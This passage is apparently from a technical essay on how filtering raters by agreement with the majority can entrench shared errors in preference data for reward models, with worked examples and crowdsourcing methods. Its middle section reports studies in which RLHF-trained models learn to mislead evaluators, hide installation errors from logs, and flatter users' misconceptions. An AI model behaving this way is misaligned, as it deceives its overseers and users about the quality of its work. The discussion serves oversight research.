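Suppose the 1,000 items are comparisons between a right and a wrong response, and the project trains a reward model on the raters' individual choices. On misleading comparisons, 34% of the full pool chooses the right response, but only 10% of the 70 raters who remain after filtering do. The reward gap in favor of the wrong response is therefore

$$\text{full pool: } \ln\frac{0.66}{0.34} = 0.66 \qquad \text{after filtering: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20$$

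With even starting odds and a KL coefficient of 0.5, training squares the odds in the raters' votes:

$$\text{full pool: } \left(\frac{0.66}{0.34}\right)^2 = 3.8 \qquad \text{after filtering: } \left(\frac{0.90}{0.10}\right)^2 = 81$$

Odds of 3.8 to 1 mean that the model trained on the full pool gives the wrong response 79% of the time. After filtering, odds of 81 to 1 mean that it does so 99% of the time. A randomly chosen rater from the full pool would pick the wrong response 66% of the time, so training amplifies the mistake even without the filter. On ordinary comparisons, the same amplification helps, and the trained model gives the right response 99.7% of the time with or without the filter. Overall, it is right on 84% of prompts with the full pool and 80% after filtering.

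The calculation assumes that the reward model has unlimited data, fits the vote shares exactly and treats all the misleading comparisons alike. It also assumes that each prompt has only two possible responses and that training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues idealize data and training in similar ways, and warn that real systems can depart from these assumptions.

Even starting odds are also a strong assumption, since a good starting model may already tend to give the right response. The filter does more damage to such a model:

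| Wrong responses before training | After training, full pool | After training, filtered pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 1% | 4% | 45% |

The reward gap is too small to overturn what a fairly confident model already does when the labels include the careful raters' votes, but it is often large enough when filtering removes them.

The filter's effect also depends on the strength of training. With a coefficient of 0.1 and even starting odds, the model would give the wrong response 99.9% of the time even with the full pool, so filtering could make little difference. Filtering also makes little difference if developers use *best-of-N*, which means generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, because only the direction of the reward gap matters. A model with even odds that generates four responses will return the wrong one on 94% of misleading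 prompts, whichever pool trained the reward model.

Replacing individual choices with majority labels exaggerates the error before training starts. If the project keeps only the majority vote from each panel of three raters, the trained model gives the wrong response 88% of the time with the full pool of raters and 99.9% of the time after filtering.

### Split votes and test labels

*Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because raters disagreed on them. Such filtering can protect a model from errors that raters share, but only if at least one rater dissents.

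In the worked example, suppose panels of three label 1,000 new comparisons and the project keeps only the unanimous ones. With the full pool of raters, it keeps about 751, and dropping the split votes lowers the label error rate from 15% to 8%. With the filtered pool, it keeps about 832, but the error rate falls only from 20% to 18%, which is more than twice the full pool's final rate.

The filter also affects the labels that the project uses to test its reward model. Suppose the reward model prefers the right response in every ordinary comparison and the wrong one in every misleading comparison. Its true accuracy is 80%, but against majority labels from panels of three, it would score 94% with the full pool and 99% with the filtered pool. A perfect reward model would score only 80% on the filtered pool's labels, so a project using those labels to choose between the two would pick the model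 that had learned the raters' mistake.

Many papers measure accuracy by agreement with a majority vote. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) created pairs of AI agents' work records, with one record in each pair designed to be better. They report that filtering the pairs with two language models raised "synthetic label accuracy", the share of these built-in labels that matched the majority vote of three people, from 73% to 85%. This is a reasonable check on qualities such as friendliness, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the three people made.

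### Models trained on evaluators who miss flaws

Experiments have confirmed that models learn to exploit what their evaluators overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the question-answering task, they used two reward models, one trained on evaluations of such answers and the other on general chatbot preferences.

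For the programs, the researchers first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

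| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The flawed reward likely caused the change, since models trained on the true measure of correctness did become more accurate and misled people far less often. Carelessness doesn't explain it, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

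These figures also matter for ranking raters by agreement. On both question tasks, the approval rate for wrong answers rose from below half to well above it. If each wrong answer fooled people at the average rate in the first row, a panel of three would approve 37% of wrong answers by majority vote before training and 72% after. Training on a shared error can therefore increase the share of misleading items. A project that screens its raters on the new model's output may be more likely to remove those who are right.

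Raters can also share an error because they all see the same incomplete evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that evaluators read. If evaluators assume that a log without errors means the installation succeeded, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, RLHF favors whatever looks best to the evaluator. The resulting model will make its work look better than it is, perform worse in order to make a good impression, or both. Having more raters read the same log would not help. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what evaluators believe the AI did and treating their feedback as a judgment of that, but acknowledges that nobody can model those beliefs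 precisely.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied which errors a model will exploit. They trained models on arithmetic with an automatic checker and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Wrongly accepting any answer that contained a chosen word was more harmful. When the word was "Certainly", the models improved but did not reach the normal level. With "python", they learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models did not exploit a false approval that occurred only half the time. This suggests another way that filtering raters could do harm, since removing dissenters makes approval of a flaw more consistent.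 In the worked example, approval of the flaw rises from 66% to 90%.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also found that rewarding wrong answers does more damage than failing to reward right ones, even when the total error is the same. Missing a bug or security flaw means rewarding a wrong answer, so it is the more damaging kind of mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average. Best-of-N selection then made models agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. As one explanation, they suggest that raters who share a user's misconception prefer the response that repeats it.

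These experiments support only the last step of the argument, that a shared error leads to a model that repeats it. They test errors by evaluators or reward models, but none of them removes raters for disagreeing and then compares the trained models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* is the closest study to vary an agreement filter, though it filtered comparisons judged by language models and kept all the judges. Two filters left shares of bad labels that differed by 4.4 percentage points, but this made no measurable difference to the trained model. Contamination of 20% or more did shrink the reward gaps. In the worked example, filtering raises the share of wrong individual choices by 4.8 points, from 17.2% to 22%. The effect on a model's average score might therefore be too small to notice, even though nearly all of the added errors fall on the misleading items.

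### Where weighting and filtering help

Removing random spam improves a reward model by widening the gap in favor of the right response, but on misleading items it widens the gap in favor of the wrong one. If a quarter of the raters clicked at random, their votes would reduce that second gap from 0.66 to 0.49, and removing them would restore it. This harm is small compared with the benefit of better labels on all other items, and much smaller than the harm of removing the careful raters.

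Two groups have shown gains from giving less weight to unreliable raters in MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 raters. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured success by how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's responses to a reference model's, after correcting for response length.

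Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, raised this win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, raised it from 35.6% to 38.3% with a method based on Dawid–Skene. Some of their other comparisons showed little gain or a small loss.

Cao and colleagues also added random errors to copies of a dataset and found that their method estimated each simulated rater's reliability accurately. It does this partly by comparing the rater's choices with the language model's own preferences. If $\eta$ is the rater's estimated reliability and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice being right, the weight on that choice is

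$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses a response that, according to the model, has only a 1% chance of being better. The method gives this label a weight of 0.08, and any weight below one half pushes training toward the opposite response. This helps if the rater misclicked, but it reverses a correct choice if the model has learned a shared error. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

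Huang and colleagues' method also gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree, which can limit the damage from a shared error. In the worked example, if all raters count equally and the method's scaling setting is 1, a misleading comparison gets a weight of 0.54 with the full pool, while an ordinary one gets 0.81. Removing the careful raters raises the misleading comparison's weight to 0.74.

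Filtering comparisons can work well too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the labels the pair kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 69% and 57% for a single older reward model.

These results are good evidence that preference data contains errors worth removing. But if people agree with the labels, or a judge prefers the trained model, they may be making the same mistake as the raters. If the judge shared the raters' error, a model that had learned that error would win more often.

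## Telling correct dissenters from bad raters

A low agreement score can't show whether a rater was careless or noticed something the others missed. Removing only the few percent of raters with the lowest scores limits how many correct dissenters are lost, but telling them apart from careless raters requires other information, such as how raters behave, how an expert judges their disputed answers, or what they expect other raters to say.

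The table shows how three kinds of rater would do on some of these checks in the worked example with 100 raters. The coin flipper is a spammer who answers yes or no at random.

| | Careful rater | Typical rater | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 78% | 94% | 50% |
| Same answer when an item is repeated | 89% | 89% | 50% |
| Right on ordinary gold questions | 95% | 95% | 50% |
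| Right on randomly drawn gold questions | 94% | 78% | 50% |
| Right on misleading gold questions | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Right when disagreeing with the majority | 82% | 33% | 20% |

The figures for repeated items assume that raters answer afresh the second time.

### Checks that ignore other raters' answers

A project can show raters some items twice, look for people who always give the same answer, and record how long they spend. Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-Vis*, used all three checks on a task with no right answers. They asked 145 people to score artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos from 1 to 7 for how pleasing they looked. Each person scored about 650 items, which took around 15 hours, and saw 12 items in each category twice. The researchers removed anyone who met one of these conditions in any category:

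- The average gap between their first and second scores for the same item was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean.
- The share of items to which they gave their favorite score was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean.
- More than 20% of their responses took less than 10 seconds for a picture or 30 seconds for a video. The researchers set these limits by doing the tasks themselves.

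These rules removed 16 people. The 129 who remained agreed very little with each other, at 0.19 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their own first and second scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. Their tastes were fairly stable but differed from person to person, and an agreement filter would have treated much of that difference as error.

Relative cutoffs can still remove good raters. If scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations flags about one person in a careful group of 145. Hayashi and colleagues applied two such cutoffs in three categories, which could flag about five careful people.

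Repeated items are easy to add because nobody needs to know the right answers. In the worked example, a project could repeat 36 items and remove anyone who gave the same answer both times on fewer than 26 of them. This would catch more than 99% of coin flippers and remove fewer than 1% of other raters. A spammer who approves everything would pass with a perfect score. Checking for constant answers would catch the spammer, but it would also flag honest raters on a task where almost every item has the same correct answer.

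Time limits can wrongly flag experts who work fast and miss spammers who have learned to wait. More detailed records of behavior may do better. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a 2018 survey of the field, cites a study in which accuracy "almost doubles in some tasks" when a project uses "gold behavior data". For projects that want to keep using agreement, Lin and colleagues' rule for AI-generated videos is a reasonable compromise, since it counted disagreement only when there was another warning sign.

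None of these checks can separate careful raters from typical ones, since both groups pay attention and are equally likely to give the same answer when asked again. A project that relies on these checks will keep its correct dissenters, but it will also keep everyone who shares the majority's error.

### Gold questions with verified answers

Gold questions can separate correct dissenters from bad raters if their answer key comes from a source that doesn't share the majority's mistake. A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is malignant, and a test that opens a file in "/safedir_private" can show whether the path check is secure.

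Some gold answers seem independent of raters' opinions but come from earlier raters. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) describes a project that had no videos with established quality scores, so the researchers collected ratings of 90 videos in a pilot study. They then used five of those videos in the main study to identify and remove unreliable raters. Raters who failed this check had disagreed with the pilot study's raters.

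The gold set for *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, started well, with a few clear examples that the researchers labeled themselves. Workers had to get at least 70% of them right. The researchers then added questions on which all three workers had given the same answer, as the crowdsourcing platform's documentation suggested. In the worked example, about 8% of the unanimous labels from panels of three are wrong, almost all of them on misleading items. On a gold set made from these labels, careful raters would score 88% and typical raters 94%.

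The researchers also revised or removed gold questions that workers kept getting wrong. This makes sense when the gold answer is mistaken or the question is unclear. But if an expert confirms the answer, the question is a misleading item, and removing it discards the best evidence of which workers notice what others miss.

The number of gold questions a project needs depends on how far apart the raters are. To tell two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each must answer roughly

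$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

randomly drawn gold questions. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of finding one between two equally accurate raters. For accuracies of 0.94 and 0.78, $n$ is about 70.

Published advice varies on how many golden questions to use. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a few tens, up to about a hundred, with certain answers and the same format and mix as the ordinary work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied tasks in which workers estimate quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives their rule of thumb as the square root of the number of labels each worker provides. For 1,000 labels that is about 32 questions, enough to distinguish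 a careful rater from a typical one slightly less than half the time. But the rule is meant for producing good combined estimates, and a project that dismisses raters needs more certainty about each one.

Misleading gold questions are far more efficient. If each rater answers five and must get at least three right, about 99% of careful raters will pass and about 99% of typical raters will fail. Easy gold questions can't separate the two groups, however many a project uses, because both groups get 95% of them right.

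A random draw of 25 items would contain five misleading ones on average. An expert who verified all 25 could identify the misleading ones by comparing the verified answers with the majority's. Most of the saving therefore comes from scoring the misleading items separately. Scoring all the gold questions together shrinks the difference between the groups, because four in five questions are ordinary items and the groups do equally well on those.

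A gold set also needs ordinary items, because a coin flipper has an even chance of getting at least three of five misleading items right. Requiring at least 16 right answers out of 20 ordinary items would stop more than 99% of coin flippers. If every misleading item is flawed code that looks correct, someone who rejects everything will get them all right, so the set should also include good code that looks flawed. The project also has to keep adding gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns that workers recognize and flag gold questions that come from a small pool.

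### Finding misleading items

Misleading items are easy to find when the answers are known. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ran two pilot studies with 150 true-or-false trivia questions for the experiment on voting rules in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They chose 80 of the questions, including 39 that most pilot participants had answered wrongly. Only 10% had been right about whether Japan has the world's highest life expectancy, and 30% about whether Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique.

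A project can do the same with its own kind of work if it can create items with known answers, for instance by planting flaws in code, as in the experiment in the first section. It can also use bugs found after release, which the original reviewers must have missed.

When the correct answers aren't known, split votes can help identify items for an expert to check. In the worked example, panels of three disagree on about 136 of the 200 misleading items and 114 of the 800 ordinary ones. An expert who checked nine split items would find about five misleading ones, but would need to check about 25 randomly chosen items to find as many. This method works only before the filter removes the careful raters, and it can't find a mistake that every rater makes.

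Even a well-made gold set covers only mistakes someone has already found. A rater who spots insecure path checks may miss flaws in encryption, and the next correct dissenter may be right about something that isn't in the gold set.

### Reviewing disputed answers before removal

Reviewing the answers that put a rater at risk of removal can reveal mistakes that no gold question covers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* mentions expert checks of selected answers as an alternative to preparing gold questions in advance.

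A careful rater in the worked example disagrees with the majority on 220 of 1,000 items and is right on 180 of those. A coin flipper disagrees on about 500 and is right on about 100 of those. An expert could check ten randomly chosen disagreements for each rater below the 0.85 threshold, and the project could keep anyone who was right on at least five. This would keep more than 99% of careful raters and about 3% of coin flippers.

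For the thirty careful raters, this means reviewing 300 disputed answers. Many concern the same items, so the expert would review about 200 distinct items, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. A much faster method is to pick ten items on which more than 20% of the pool dissented and score every rater against the expert's answers. This takes less than two hours, and the careful raters would get about nine right and the typical raters about one.

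Dissent may also be concentrated enough to make sampling easier. *Minority Reports* (2025) modeled how often workers who labeled image crops disagreed with the majority, and found that the rates were highly skewed across images and workers. A project could use such a model to choose which answers to review. The model predicts disagreement with the majority vote, not error, as the paper points out, so a high predicted rate is a reason to check an answer rather than discard it.

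When a review overturns the majority's answer, the project should credit the correct dissenters and mark down everyone who gave the majority's answer. Suppose the expert reviews every dissenting answer, and the project credits the correct ones but assumes that every answer matching the majority was right. Careful raters would score 96%, but so would typical raters, because their mistakes on misleading items would match the majority and be counted as correct.

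Review doesn't help if the reviewer shares the majority's error. A reviewer who is no better than a typical rater will uphold about 9% of a careful rater's disputed answers and 6% of a coin flipper's. The project would then remove the careful rater with more confidence than before. The reviewer should therefore come from outside the pool, have relevant knowledge that the raters lack, and not know which answer the majority gave.

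Statistical models can correct for some differences between reviewers. Baba's *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* describes a model in which each reviewer's score for a piece of work equals its true quality plus the reviewer's bias and noise. The model can adjust for a strict or lenient reviewer, but it doesn't help if all the reviewers overlook the same bug.

Raters' reasons make reviewing easier, because checking a flaw takes less skill than finding it. A reviewer who would have missed the problem in the "/safedir" function can test it in a minute once a rater writes that "/safedir_private" gets through. The OpenAI study of critiques in the first section offers some support for this. Critiques can also mislead, so the best reasons are ones a reviewer can test.

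*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a related approach by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who collected raters' explanations for their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, then had the explanations evaluated to separate errors from valid disagreement. Explanations take time to write, so a project that demands them only from dissenters gives raters another reason to go along with the majority. It could avoid this by also asking for explanations of a random sample of other answers.

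### Why confidence isn't enough

A simpler approach might be to ask raters how sure they are and trust dissenters who are very confident. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested a version of this idea. Participants judged on their own which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and said how confident they were. Koriat later paired them up and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident member. He deliberately included questions that most people got wrong.

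| Share of answers that were right | More accurate member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Choosing the more confident answer improved accuracy when most people were right and reduced it when most were wrong. Koriat concludes that confidence tracks consensus rather than accuracy, even when people don't know what others answered. His explanation, which resembles Litvinova and colleagues' model of cues, is that people feel confident when the cues they happen to think of support the same answer. On a misleading question, those who choose the wrong answer therefore tend to be more confident than those who choose the right one.

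Misplaced confidence is a serious problem for weighting votes by confidence. Baba describes a model that estimates how often each worker reports high confidence when right and when wrong, which can correct for workers who are always overconfident. But the model assumes these rates are the same on every item, so it can't correct for workers who are overconfident only on misleading items.

A security specialist who has found a working exploit may be an exception, because the exploit is a cue that the other raters don't have. But Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can be insufficient even when everyone reasons perfectly. In their example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On both questions, two-thirds say yes and are 67% sure, while one-third say no and are 83% sure. The right answer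 is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

### The surprisingly popular rule

The two questions differ in how people expect others to vote. In the example, people predict on average that 81% will say yes to Philadelphia and 42% will say yes to Columbia. In fact, 67% say yes to each, which is fewer than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer. Here that means no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia, and both are correct.

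The rule relies on the correct minority being able to anticipate the majority's wrong answer. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement.

Suppose 34 of the 100 raters in the worked example report a flaw in a misleading item. They know that such flaws are easy to miss and predict, on average, that 40% of raters will report it. The other 66 see nothing wrong and predict 10%. The average prediction is

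$$0.34 \times 40\% + 0.66 \times 10\% \approx 20\%$$

The actual share is 34%, so the rule labels the code as flawed even though 66% of raters approved it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 yes/no items about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. In the art study, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals recognized this only 10% of the time. The rule made it easier for a minority to prevail by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

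The rule did least well with Mechanical Turk workers, reducing errors on trivia questions by 14%. Their average predictions were between 40% and 60% for most questions, which left little room for a minority answer to be more popular than predicted. If the average prediction for the flawed code were 40% instead of 20%, the rule would pick the majority's answer.

It also needs more raters than most projects use. In a panel of three, one vote is 33% of the total, above the predicted 20%, so a single report of a flaw would decide the label. Panels would then label 72% of misleading items correctly, up from 27% under majority voting. But if predictions follow the same pattern on ordinary items, a single mistake would also overturn a correct majority, and accuracy on those items would fall from 99% to 86%. Overall accuracy would be 83%, compared with 85% under majority voting. A small project would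 do better to treat a surprising vote as a reason to consult an expert.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on forecasts. They used quizzes to identify the people who knew most about football and politics, and recruited most of the basketball forecasters from online fan forums.

| Forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
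|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small, and on football the rule did worse than a majority vote among students in general. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of elections right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. Forecasting is a hard test because nobody knows the answer yet, so there may be no informed minority to find. Finding a hidden bug is more like naming the capital of Pennsylvania, because the answer already exists and a minority of raters may know it.

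Raters could also manipulate the result by submitting false predictions. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with Prelec's earlier scoring method, which also rewards accurate predictions. *Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) proves that the rule withstands strategic answers on yes/no questions but not, in general, on questions with more options. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that more options also mean more work for raters, who have to predict the share of votes for each one.

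Predictions can also be used to weight individual raters. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask people for the probability that a statement is true and for the average probability they expect others to give. Each person's weight is proportional to the gap between the two:

$$w_i \propto |P_i - M_i|$$

where $P_i$ is the person's own probability and $M_i$ is the average they expect from others. Suppose the 34 raters who see the flaw think there is a 10% chance that the code is secure and expect others to say 75% on average. The other 66 say 90% and expect 88%. The simple average is 63%, but the weighted average is only 15%, because people who expect everyone to agree with them get almost no weight.

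Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements with 459 people. A version that also pushed the final probabilities away from 50% scored about 6 points higher than simple averaging on a 100-point scale of forecast accuracy. The method needs no gold answers, but it gives a large weight to anyone who is sure of an unpopular view, even if they are wrong. It can still help a project recognize carelessness, because a rater who correctly predicts that most people will approve the code, and rejects it anyway, probably hasn't clicked at random.

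### Searching for a small group of experts

Other methods look for experts in the pattern of answers across many questions, without asking raters anything extra. Baba describes one that uses *hyper questions*, which are sets of ordinary questions treated as one:

1. Form many sets of, say, three questions.
2. Join each worker's answers to a set into one string, such as "ABC".
3. Take the most common string for each set.
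4. Split the winning strings back into single answers, and take a majority vote among them for each question.

This favors experts if everyone else is guessing. On a question with five options, two guessers match 20% of the time, while two experts who are each right 90% of the time match about 81% of the time. On three such questions, the guessers match on all three less than 1% of the time and the experts about 54%. A few experts can outvote a crowd of guessers because the guessers' answers are scattered over 125 possible strings.

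Kawase and colleagues search for the experts themselves. For each pair of workers, their method calculates how unlikely their number of matching answers would be if they agreed only at the pool's average rate. The less likely the number, the stronger the pair's link. The method then repeatedly removes the worker whose links to the remaining workers have the smallest total strength. Of the groups that remained at each stage, it chooses the one whose most weakly linked member has the largest total, which they call the *expert core*.

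A project can then take a majority vote within the core or use a method called Top-2. Top-2 starts with the last two workers left and accepts their answer if they agree. If they don't, it adds workers in reverse order of removal until two of them give the same answer. Kawase and colleagues tested both methods on six sets of difficult questions with four to six options. Each set had been answered in full by 36 to 111 workers.

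| Share of questions right | Majority vote | Hyper questions | Vote within expert core | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| English | 47% | 54% | 40% | 73% |
| Information technology | 76% | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| Medicine | 67% | 85% | 97% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 55% | 61% | 65% | 90% |

The gains over majority voting are large, though each set had only 20 to 36 questions. Top-2 got 18 of the 20 science questions right, and majority voting got 11. A project can therefore sometimes identify a correct minority from the answers alone.

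These results don't carry over to errors that many raters share. Kawase and colleagues assume that non-experts guess at random, and Baba notes that methods of this kind assume reliable workers agree on the correct answer. In the worked example, both methods favor the typical raters, as Dawid–Skene does. On a set of three misleading items, about 51 raters would give the same three wrong answers and about 22 would give the three right ones. The expert-core program would remove all thirty careful raters first and return the seventy typical ones. Top-2 would then get about 97% of the misleading items wrong.

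### Separating group disagreement from spam

NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, assumes that a group of raters can differ from the majority for a good reason. It extends MACE by replacing the single true answer for each item with a separate one for each group. A rater's estimated competence falls when they disagree with their own group, but not when their group disagrees with the others.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, who labeled 500 items with five answers each. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers even when the groups disagreed often, while majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE got worse as disagreement increased. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

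NUTMEG needs many more answers per item to identify a small group's answers accurately. In a simulation with disagreement on 20% of items, it identified a group's answers with 92% accuracy from five answers per item when the group made up 30% of raters. When the group made up 10%, even 15 answers per item weren't enough to reach that accuracy. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on other labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

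The model could protect the careful raters in the worked example if the project knew how to separate them from typical raters, perhaps by security training. Each rater would then match their own group's answers 94% of the time, so the competence parameter $\theta$ would be about 0.88 for everyone, whereas MACE gives careful raters only 0.56. Grouping raters by age or gender wouldn't help unless it happened to make the same separation, because typical raters would still be the majority in each group.

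A project without such information could group raters by how they answer. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes a method for clustering people who label similarly, and Ivey and colleagues suggest using such clusters in NUTMEG, though they haven't tested the combination. In the worked example, careful raters agree with each other on 89% of items and with typical raters on 76%, so the two groups should be easy to separate given enough shared items. Coin flippers wouldn't form a group of their own, because they agree with each other only half the time.

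NUTMEG would then return two sets of labels that conflict on the misleading items. Only one group can be right on a factual question, but NUTMEG can't show which, and neither can the models that allow for dependent errors. An expert could check a random sample of the conflicts. Five checks would usually be enough to show which group to trust more, but not to justify relabeling all 200 items. Even if the smaller group were right in all thirty of thirty checks, it could still be wrong on up to about 10% of the rest.
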